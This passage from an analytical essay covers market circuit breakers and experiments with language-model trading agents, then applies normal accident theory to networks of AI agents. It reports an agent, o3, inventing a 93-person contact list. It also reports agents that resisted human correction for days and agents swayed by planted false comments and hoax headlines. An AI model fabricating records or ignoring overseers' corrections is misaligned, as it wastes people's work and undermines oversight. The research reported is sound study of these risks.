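where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with a market in which the typical move has risen by half, to 1.5 per cent.

| Distance to the threshold | Chance of a halt within an hour, typical move 1% | Typical move 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 5% | 18% |
| 1 point | 32% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 62% | 74% |

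The chance of a halt rises steeply down the middle column, even without a magnet effect. The magnet effect would be a shift from the middle column to the right-hand one as the market nears the threshold. Knowing only that markets down 6 per cent often reach 7 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the effect exists.

Chen and his colleagues looked for the difference in records of individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured the distance to the nearest threshold at each moment, which let them include days without a halt. Consistent with the model, as the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises.

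Higher volatility near a circuit-breaker threshold does not prove that the threshold causes it, because volatility also rises in falling markets without circuit breakers, and markets are close to the threshold mainly after a large fall. Comparing falls of equal size under different rules could help separate the two effects. A market down 6 per cent was four points from the first US threshold when it was 10 per cent, but is one point from the current threshold of 7 per cent. If volatility at 6 per cent down is much higher now, other things being equal, the threshold is the more likely cause.

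### China's four days

China adopted a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after share prices fell sharply in 2015. A fall of 5 per cent paused trading, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The breaker halted trading on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four trading days, and the authorities abolished it soon afterwards.

Chen blames the low threshold. Chinese shares fluctuate more than American ones, so a 5 per cent fall may reflect ordinary news, and a circuit breaker set at that level will often stop people who have good reasons to trade. He told Vereckey that the threshold should depend on a market's normal volatility, which would have meant a higher threshold in China than in the United States.

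The narrow gap between the two thresholds probably mattered as well. Once trading resumed after the pause, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. The US halt of 1997 had a similar design. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 350 points and reopened at 3:06. Within 24 minutes the index had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The working group reports a consensus that the thresholds had been too low, and a belief that their closeness, together with the threat of an early close, may have added to the selling. The present US thresholds are 7, 13 and 20 per cent, and only the last closes the market for the rest of the day.

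China also limits how far an individual share's price may move in a day, and studies of these limits disagree about their effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that they calm trading. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020), a study of the 2015 crash, supports the magnet effect instead. It found that the longer a share remained hard to trade, the more shares investors offered for sale. The limit could have caused that pattern, but so could bad news that made investors keen to sell and buyers scarce.

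*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a later study by Wang, Kim and colleagues, examined how the two market-wide halts affected trader behaviour and the related market in B-shares, a separate class of Chinese shares. Its conclusions are also unfavourable. But with only two halts, both in a week of heavy selling, nobody can say how much better those days would have gone without them.

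### Halts that led to more halts

US shares opened very badly on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that SEC staff counted 1,278 price-limit halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, while 80 per cent of all exchange-traded products had none. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, counted more than 1,300 halts and noted that some came within a minute of trading starting or resuming.

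The New York Stock Exchange's protections against extreme falls may have triggered the funds' own price limits. Because of these protections, nearly half of the shares that the funds held did not start trading at the opening. A fund is worth about as much as the shares it holds, so its value is harder to judge when some of them are not trading. For example, a fund might hold equal amounts of ten shares, five of which have opened 6 per cent down. If the other five could open anywhere between 6 and 12 per cent down, the fund's fair value is between 6 and 9 per cent down. A cautious market maker will offer to buy only near or below the bottom of that range, and these low offers can push the fund through its price limit.

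This is the kind of hidden connection between safeguards that normal accident theory predicts. This connection cannot explain all of the morning's volatility, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the SEC's study concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse, so there may have been other causes.

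Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 funds, or 19.2 per cent, were halted. The halts followed a surge in trading and a withdrawal of offers. They were more likely in funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 and less likely in funds whose shares changed hands often. The study is more informative than a description of the halted funds alone because it compares them with the funds that kept trading.

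Exchanges later limited the price at which a halted fund could reopen, and extended the reopening auction if the price fell outside those limits. During the market-wide halts of March 2020, two exchanges had such limits and Nasdaq did not. Funds without the limits were more likely to hit another price-limit pause within 5 or 30 minutes of reopening. This suggests that how a halt ends matters as much as when it starts, although the funds also differed in other ways because each exchange lists its own.

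### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker had been used only once before 2020. In March of that year, as the pandemic spread, it stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
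| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, as did about 900,000 series of options. Futures stopped about a minute later, after some 4,400 further contracts had changed hands, because staff at the Chicago exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and halted trading manually. Since October 2020, Chicago's index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a price to go by. Markets lacked this coordination in 2010, when shares kept trading during Chicago's five-second pause.

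The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It compared the four days with January 2020 and with the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. Quotes fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. The group concluded that later volatility was about the same as in January, but in its more detailed analysis it found this only for funds. The success was much more modest for other securities, where volatility settled at about the level of the other turbulent days.

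The group's case against the magnet effect is weaker still. The index kept falling after each halt and stopped at various points, and the group took this as a sign that the 7 per cent threshold had not drawn the index towards it. But the magnet effect is about selling before a halt, and a later fall does not show that nobody rushed to sell beforehand. The group also noted that the index came within a percentage point of the 13 per cent threshold on 16 March, and that on 11 March it fell 6.07 per cent before turning back. These are fair counterexamples to the claim that the index always reaches a threshold once it gets close, but they don't rule out a moderate magnet effect.

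Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, most shares in the index had not had their opening auction before the halt, so there was little price movement towards the threshold to study. Only the 18 March halt followed a long decline, in which prices fell for about two hours.

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, summarizes a study of individual trades and quotes in shares near the bottom of the S&P 500 and just outside it. Traders held back from aggressive orders right before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. After the halts, returns stabilized and selling pressure eased. The federation represents exchanges, and exchange staff helped write the working group's report, so both bodies were assessing their own members' safeguard. Their data shouldn't be dismissed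 for that reason. But Chen, who has no such stake, saw no obvious sign of dysfunction as the index neared the threshold that same month, and thought the market would probably have been fine without stopping.

### Volatility, liquidity and accurate prices

Some of the disagreement arises because "calming the market" can mean several things, and a halt may improve one while damaging another.

| | Favourable to halts | Unfavourable to halts |
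|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Lower after the March 2020 halts | Higher as S&P 500 futures neared a threshold, 2013 to 2020 |
| Liquidity | Opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as January's openings | Firms were more reluctant to supply offers than after halts in single shares |
| Accuracy of prices | Prices carried more information once trading resumed in March 2020 | No new prices during a halt; funds may have lost their guide prices in August 2015 |

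The entries on volatility are compatible because traders can rush to sell as a halt approaches and trade more calmly once it is over. A study that begins when trading resumes will record only the benefit. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) observe that most empirical work has looked at performance after the event. They found that the dispute had gone unresolved for nearly three decades.

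The liquidity finding about reluctant firms is more credible because it comes from the World Federation of Exchanges itself. One possible reason for their reluctance is that a firm can still hedge in related shares or funds when a single share is halted, but not when the whole market is.

The theoretical case for halts is weakest on price accuracy. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that in most models any stoppage does harm, because prices cannot reflect new information while trading is stopped. These models generally assume that investors could have traded sensibly in the meantime. If half the market suspects a data error, as in May 2010, prices may contain little information for a halt to suppress.

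### Why halts are hard to evaluate

Halts happen only on bad days, so simply comparing days with and without them will make circuit breakers look very harmful. Before the opening on 16 March 2020, the price of the fund SPY had already ranged over almost 10 per cent, compared with an average of 0.66 per cent in January. Price-limit pauses in single shares cluster in the same way. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28 per cent of shares listed on the two main US exchanges had at least one such pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4 per cent in January.

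Comparing the minutes before and after a halt creates the opposite error. Suppose volatility in each 15-minute period is equally likely to be 10 or 30, regardless of earlier periods, and a halt comes only after a period at 30. Volatility afterwards will average 20. The halt will seem to have reduced volatility by a third even though it had no effect, because less extreme periods usually follow extreme ones.

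*Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and were among the countries with the largest losses. The breakers may have failed, or these countries may have adopted strict rules because their markets were prone to large falls. Comparisons between countries are therefore weak evidence of whether circuit breakers work.

A fair test would compare equally bad days with and without a halt. The federation's comparison of shares inside and outside the S&P 500 cannot do this, since a market-wide halt stops both groups. It shows only that membership of the index made little difference. Days on which the market almost reached the threshold would make a better comparison, but there are hardly any. The S&P 500 fell at least 6 per cent on five days between the introduction of the current rules and March 2021, and four of them had a halt. *The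 magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pools nine circuit breaker events from six countries, which helps a little, but all nine came from March 2020, when every market was reacting to the same pandemic.

Single-share pauses are much more common than market-wide halts, which makes their effects easier to study. An exchange could randomly assign each pause a length of, say, five or ten minutes, then compare prices and offers in the two groups an hour after each pause began. Both groups would contain equally bad moments, so any consistent difference would come from the extra five minutes. This would show whether a longer pause works better than a shorter one, but not whether traders rush to sell before a pause begins. To study that, the exchange would also have to vary the threshold that triggers a pause, and some investors would lose money because their share was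 assigned the worse rule.

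## Simulated markets and trading by AI agents

In a simulated market, a researcher can make every trader four times faster to see whether crashes get worse, which no regulator would do in a real market. The researcher can also change the variety of traders or a safeguard while keeping everything else the same, and run the same hour of market stress hundreds of times. The results depend on the rules the researcher chose, so a simulation can show that a mechanism works and how strong it has to be, but not how often it operates in a real market.

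Earlier models of this kind dealt with banks. In 2015 Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi studied how a loss at one bank spreads to others through unsecured loans, according to the survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020). Dense links make the system more stable when losses are small but more fragile when losses are large, according to another survey, *Networks* (2016).

Suppose each of ten banks has capital of $10 million, and one of them loses $30 million. Its lenders bear the $20 million that its own capital cannot cover. If the other nine banks all lent it equal amounts, each loses about $2.2 million and survives. If the banks are linked only in pairs, the failed bank's one partner loses $20 million and fails too. If the first bank loses $130 million instead, nine equal lenders each lose about $13.3 million and all ten banks fail, whereas with pairs only two fail and outside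 creditors bear the rest.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) studied the question for funds that own some of the same assets. Trouble spreads between such funds through prices, as in the earlier example of two funds with the same bonds. In the basic version of the simulation, each fund was randomly linked to about half of the assets on average. Other versions varied the number and pattern of these links. In more recent simulations, AI systems make the trading decisions.

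### Language models that trade alike

A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to instructions. When connected to market data and a trading account, it becomes an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as write text. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked whether more capable models trade more alike and how this affects prices.

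Each trading decision can be split into a corrective part and a remainder. If an asset worth $120 trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying due to the $20 gap. The remainder may come from a recent trend, a news story or the agent's own cash position. Across many agents, the remainders cancel out if they are unrelated but add up if they are similar.

In the first experiment, seven models (the paper lists eight) each responded to 64 situations that differed in price gap, trend, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per situation, removed the corrective part and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more alike in pairs that scored higher on two general measures of ability, neither of which tests trading. Ability and a shared supplier together explained 47.5 per cent of the variation between pairs with one measure of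 ability and 58 per cent with the other. Sharing a supplier made no significant difference, so a firm that switches supplier may gain less variety than it expects.

The trend is less certain than the reported p-values of about 0.001 suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The two measures of ability also rank some models differently. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano has the second-lowest score on one and the third-highest on the other. A weaker model may also answer more erratically, which would make its answers less similar to those of any other model.

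The second experiment simulated a market with one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. In each simulation, agents that all ran on the same model traded alongside noise traders, which bought and sold at random, and a market maker, which quoted buying and selling prices 0.5 per cent apart. The agents saw recent prices, their own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the true value. Ross and colleagues measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

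Tracking error fell steadily as agents replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the error depended on how strongly the model responded to a price gap.

| Model | Units traded per unit of price gap | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Similar behaviour did no harm here because the agents shared information that was roughly right. In the third experiment, every agent also received eight comments each round with the false claim that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Tracking error in a market with only AI agents was then five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's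 did so when the comments were false.

This order matches the paper's title, since the most capable model did worst, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Ross and colleagues do not report how many agents were in the market, and they acknowledge that the effect of population size still needs testing.

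### A risk that more agents cannot dilute

A formula shows why the number of agents may matter little. If each agent's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average error of N agents has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N.

The second term shrinks as agents join, but the first does not.

| Agents | Variance of the average, independent errors | Variance with a correlation of 0.3 |
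|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.301 |

A thousand correlated agents thus average out their errors about as well as three independent ones. Real correlations may be higher. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.68 by the same formula.

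Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same reasoning to rare, severe faults. They consider agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many firms adapt to their own uses. A fault in that model reaches every agent at once, much as a common-cause failure disables several backups together. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

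Their measure of risk is the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of periods. In their illustration, ordinary errors cause each agent an average harm of 0.15. In 3 per cent of periods, a fault in the shared model adds a harm of 1 to each agent. With many agents, the harm from ordinary errors averages out to 0.15 per agent in every period. The worst 5 per cent of periods include the 3 per cent with the fault, so the average harm across that 5 per cent is 3/5 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding more agents cannot lower this figure. Without the shared fault, it would settle at 0.15.

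Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before trouble starts, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. Their mathematics is sound, but they assume the fault they warn about. They chose their numbers for illustration and say estimating real ones is the main unsolved problem.

Using different models may not be enough to stop agents from moving together, because they can also copy one another. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, the harm doubles, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. A constant amount of copying increases the average harm without creating a new shared risk, but copying that increases under stress does create one. Suppose agents with no shared model each have a harm of 0.15 before copying, and each adds 10 per cent of its peers' average harm in normal periods and 60 per cent in the worst 3 per cent of periods.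 In the worst periods, the harm per agent rises from 0.15 ÷ 0.9 = 0.167 to 0.15 ÷ 0.4 = 0.375 for all agents at once.

Nobody has tested whether AI agents copy more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They describe a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models repeated a trading game that finance professionals had played. The models followed their own private information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, and the professionals did so in 46 to 51 per cent. Models that Hansen and Lee told to maximize profit sometimes followed the crowd when that was profitable. The tendency to copy therefore depends partly on the instructions a firm gives its agent.

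The models in the same experiment also shared a weakness. When Hansen and Lee marked good news in red and bad news in green, about a quarter of all decisions became plain errors, although the stated probabilities had not changed. The models had apparently learned the human convention that green means good and red means bad. Firms that test their agents only with the usual colours would all miss this weakness.

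### One false headline

Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to reply. Seven came with code, but none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The designs are research prototypes that cannot send orders to an exchange by themselves, so the finding applies to designs developers might copy rather than to systems brokers already use.

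Wang and Saxena tested how agents would react to bad news by giving three models 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash sold every time, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77 per cent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had fallen 6 per cent and the holding was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

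Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes, including a false report about President Obama that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96 per cent. A firm that tests an agent on famous past events may therefore be measuring what the agent remembers about them.

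Wang and Saxena then built a market for one stock with a constant true value of $100 a share and ran it for an hour in one-second steps. Value traders bought when the price was below $100, and bought more the further it fell. Up to 800 AI agents held 300 shares each, and each made a decision every four minutes at staggered times, about as often as one of the published designs could. They acted with the probabilities measured in the earlier test. In a check with 200 agents, live calls to Luna gave the same result, a crash in nine out of ten runs.

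By itself, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5 per cent below the true value) in 2 per cent of runs. That share rose to 30 per cent with 150 agents, 92 per cent with 200 and 100 per cent with 300. Together, the agents sold less than a sell program that the market could absorb, but they sold within four minutes, faster than the value traders could buy.

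The other main test was a large sale like the one in May 2010. Without any AI agents, this sale lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. The table shows what happened with 400 agents when one feature changed at a time. In every row except the one with three models, all the agents follow DeepSeek's decisions.

| Setting | Headline runs that crashed | Deepest fall after the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions every four minutes | 100% | 17.3% |
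| Decisions every minute | 100% | 35.9% |
| A different interval for each agent, from one to ten minutes | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 100% | 14.1% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down pauses | 100% | 12.9% |

The exact sizes are uncertain because Wang and Saxena collected only nine answers for each market situation. When they resampled those answers, the fall, originally 17.3 per cent, ranged from 15.8 to 18.1 per cent.

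### Safeguards in the simulated market

Limit Up-Limit Down triggered no trading pauses in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its price band is centred on the average price of the previous five minutes. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the band moved down with the price.

Two other safeguards worked much better. One froze all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for a language model. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. Together they reduced the average fall after the headline from 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and after the large sale from 17.3 per cent to 9.2 per cent, the same as with no agents. However, 400 Gemini agents set off the freeze an average of 2.4 times an hour even when there was no shock.

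Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Adding the freeze did not prevent this after the large sale, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The two loss limits had the same threshold and differed only in whether they stopped the agent or made it sell. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a safeguard can make a crash worse, although only in a simulation.

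Whether the freeze works depends on which traders it stops. In this simulated market, the AI agents were mostly sellers during a crash, and the value traders who bought from them never stopped trading. In May 2010, many of the programs that paused belonged to firms that normally offered to buy. A freeze on AI agents could do similar harm if the agents became important buyers.

### Similarity, tight coupling and complexity

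Discussions of AI trading often combine similarity, timing and lack of slack, which these results help to separate. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, defines execution coupling as "the degree to which multiple agents respond to similar signals on similar timescales". This definition combines similarity with timing, while Perrow's tight coupling is a lack of slack. Gong proposes that stronger execution coupling makes herding, sudden withdrawals of offers and large price swings more likely, but does not test this. The paper's market model is conceptual, and its empirical part examines how the shares of 31 companies reacted to announcements about AI, including announcements about its ability to modernize old software.

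Similar agents can be loosely coupled. In Wang and Saxena's market, 400 agents with identical decision rules crashed the price in every headline run when they all decided every four minutes. They crashed it in only 13 per cent of runs when their intervals varied, which gave the value traders more time to buy. This slack has limits, since 600 agents with varied intervals still caused a crash in 97 per cent of runs.

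Agents built on different models can also act alike. The mixture of three models crashed the price in every headline run because all three sold on the headline. After the large sale, the same mixture reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.8 per cent because Luna did not sell when prices dropped. Mixing models helps only when the agents respond differently to the event that occurs, so a regulator cannot judge the benefit by counting suppliers.

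Neither Ross and colleagues nor Wang and Saxena set out to vary interactive complexity. Their markets have one asset and a few rules, and the main crashes follow a predictable path in which many holders sell faster than others can buy. By Perrow's definitions, these crashes are closer to component failure accidents than to normal accidents.

The simulations contain one small example of the unplanned interactions that Perrow meant. Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, including one that sells when prices fall. With 400 Luna agents, which had previously ignored price changes, this deepened the fall after the large sale from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent, even though making the agents less alike should have made the market safer. Overall, the simulations support the part of Perrow's theory about coupling but provide little evidence for or against the part about complexity. *Agentic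 Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, calls flash crashes and simultaneous exits "mechanistically plausible", and the simulations don't justify a stronger claim.

### AI agents in real markets

Some AI agents already trade with real money. According to Wang and Saxena, the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. They also report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by such agents.

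The number of accounts does not show how much the agents trade, which models they use or whether customers approve their orders. The official warnings concern what might happen. Gong expects most institutions to adopt "bounded autonomy", in which agents analyse news and prepare orders within limits that people set. Most automated trading still comes from conventional programs, which react within milliseconds. Wang and Saxena timed one AI design that took more than four minutes to make a decision, long enough for an attentive person to step in.

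Wang and Saxena estimate that 1,500 agents, about 1 per cent of Robinhood's reported accounts, could crash a market five times as deep as their basic one. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 hold the same share and follow the same model's decisions. Their basic market is also thin enough that selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent. The estimate is therefore more relevant to a small company's shares than to the market as a whole.

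### What the simulations leave out

Ross and colleagues point out that real markets contain related assets, traders who adapt and offers that come and go. Wang and Saxena's agents also own their shares outright, so no lender can force them to sell, and there is no second market where arbitrage could spread trouble. These simplifications make the simulated markets safer than real ones. Others make them more dangerous, such as having agents sell everything in a single order. When Wang and Saxena split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes after the headline, but 400 agents still caused a crash every time.

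Language models may also be poor substitutes for human investors. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes year-long simulations in which models could switch trading style every ten trading days. Their choices only partly matched theories of how human investors behave. This problem does not arise when a simulation uses the models to represent AI agents.

The most important assumption in these simulations is that the value traders never stop buying out of fear, reach a limit or pause because their data look wrong. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' demand, the large sale lowered the price by 18.4 per cent without any AI agents. That was slightly more than the 17.3 per cent fall when they added 400 DeepSeek agents, which sell when prices fall, to the original market. A simulation that gave the value traders the safeguards real trading firms use could show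 whether a freeze on AI agents still helps when the buyers are also likely to leave.

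## What the theory implies for networks of AI agents

In the simulated markets, AI agents affected one another mainly by moving prices. Agents that do other kinds of work may also exchange messages, edit the same files, start new agents and deal with agents owned by others. Many of these links are the kind Perrow called complex.

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI as early as 2018, in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) examines groups of agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai et al., 2025) summarizes that paper's three classes of failure as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is the closest to a normal accident because it can happen even when the agents' goals agree.

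Few organizations connect agents on purpose yet. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, consulted firms in insurance, finance and online trade for a government report in August 2026. The report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), found that the main exception was coding tools, which start helper agents for parts of a job. Customer-service systems with several agents often have only one active at a time. The theory therefore matters more for systems that organizations may soon build than for most they run now.

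### Eight signs of complexity

| Perrow's feature | Its form among AI agents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | Agents work in the same folders, calendars and code | Good |
| Shared parts | Many agents run on one model or call one tool | Good |
| Interlocking subsystems | An agent starts others and passes on its authority | Good |
| Few substitutes | Another model can often take over the job | Poor |
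| Feedback loops | One agent's output comes back later as another's evidence | Good |
| Controls with several purposes | One permission may allow reading, sending and deleting | Depends on the design |
| Indirect information | Agents and staff read reports of work instead of checking it | Good |
| Nobody fully understands the process | Owners cannot see into one another's systems | Good |

Indirect information can cause trouble in a network of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent managing an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but too weak for a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as usual. Demand surges and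 the substation fails again, although neither agent has broken down.

The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. The formula used for pairs of safeguards gives 45 possible links for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Most of these links need not exist. If each of 1,000 agents exchanges messages with only five others, the network has 2,500 links, about 0.5 per cent of the maximum.

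A count of message links can badly understate a network's complexity. If 1,000 agents can all edit one folder, any agent can affect any other without sending it a message. An engineer's diagram would show the 1,000 connections to the folder but not the 499,500 pairs of agents that can affect each other through it.

### How much slack agents have

Perrow's list of features for tight coupling fits less well.

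| Perrow's feature | Its form among AI agents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | Most office tasks can wait, but some bids and payments cannot | Usually poor |
| Fixed order of steps | An agent can often change the order | Poor |
| Only one method | An agent can try another tool or approach | Poor |
| Little to spare | Owners can buy more computing power but not more staff attention at short notice | Mixed |
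| Buffers only where designers put them | Approval steps and saved copies have to exist beforehand | Good |

By this list alone, a network of office agents belongs near the university on Perrow's chart, because it has many unexpected interactions and plenty of slack. But agents may pass an error through many steps before a person has read the first message. Reid and colleagues (2026) also point out that an owner cannot reverse a deal with another organization without its consent. A supplier, for example, may have shipped the goods by the time the owner objects.

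### A race between people and the failure

Coupling can have a unit if it compares the speed of people with the speed of the failure:

coupling = (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop) ÷ time the failure needs to spread.

When the fraction is above 1, people respond too late. One candidate for the denominator is contagion velocity, which Bisconti and colleagues define as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. They propose it as a concept and report no measurements.

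Suppose one of 1,000 agents picks up a false figure, and the number of agents using it doubles every five minutes. Staff need 10 minutes to notice the error, 15 to understand it and 5 to stop the agents. That totals 30 minutes, about what Tyler Capital needed with a rehearsed procedure. The error would reach half the agents after about nine doublings, or 45 minutes, so the coupling is 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67. By the time staff stop the agents, 64 of them have the false figure.

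| Setting | Minutes to reach half | Minutes people need | Coupling | Agents affected at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5 minutes | 45 | 30 | 0.67 | 64 |
| Doubles every 2 minutes | 18 | 30 | 1.67 | Nearly all |
| Doubles every 2 minutes, faster staff | 18 | 12 | 0.67 | 64 |
| As in the second row, but each step takes 5 minutes longer | 63 | 30 | 0.48 | About 20 |

Using half the agents as the threshold is arbitrary and can mislead. In a network of a million agents, the slower failure would take 95 minutes to reach half, and the coupling would fall to 0.32, even though 64 agents would have the false figure after 30 minutes, just as in the smaller network. A fixed amount of harm is a better threshold. If it is set at 50 affected agents, the error reaches it in 28 minutes in both networks, and the coupling is just above 1.

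How tightly a network is coupled also depends on the kind of failure. A fault in a model that every agent uses reaches all of them at once, so no team of people can respond fast enough. For slower failures, staff could plant a harmless false record and time both its spread and their own response. This would give owners a numerical measure of coupling, which Perrow never had, but it would not measure complexity.

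### What has happened among agents so far

The best-described accident was small and happened in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. o3 asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that the four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was no list.

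A false claim, an attempt to help and a shared folder had combined in a way nobody planned. The only loss was working time, because nothing important depended on the list. This fits normal accident theory, in which complex interactions are expected to cause little harm when coupling is loose. The incident also shows that noticing a failure may be easier than stopping it. People had seen the error, but stopping it took days because they could not get the agents to accept the correction.

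Accounts this detailed are rare. Reid and colleagues found that real-world data on agent failures were scarce, and they expect reputational concerns to keep limiting what becomes public.

Other evidence comes from experiments that Reid and colleagues cite in their 2026 report. Barrak studied a chain of three agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticized the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Kraidia and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault into a group debate by adding one persuasive agent that argued for false answers, and the group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points.

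Both experiments show that agents are poor safeguards against one another's errors, but they are weaker evidence of normal accidents. When a bad plan ruins each later step, the accident is a component failure accident, because engineers could have foreseen the sequence. In a similar case imagined in the 2025 report, a simple sequence of errors causes extensive damage. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and three other agents order materials, rearrange a factory and book lorries to match.

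Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly a third of the failures they examined to miscoordination between agents. According to Bisconti and colleagues' summary, the other two classes were faults in the system's design and in checking the work. By this count, interaction between agents is a common cause of failure but not the main one.

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built small simulated workplaces to look for interactions more directly. In one of them, five agents in different service roles can each compensate a customer up to a local limit, while a company-wide cap applies to the total. Two payments that are each permitted can together exceed the cap. The customer's case still closes successfully, so a firm that counted only completed tasks would miss the failure.

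Ma and colleagues call this an interaction failure only if the record shows where the roles interacted, how that interaction contributed to the violation, which rule no longer held, and which logged steps prove each of these points. Finding several faults is not enough. This standard separates interactions from coincidences better than Perrow's does, and market investigators could borrow it.

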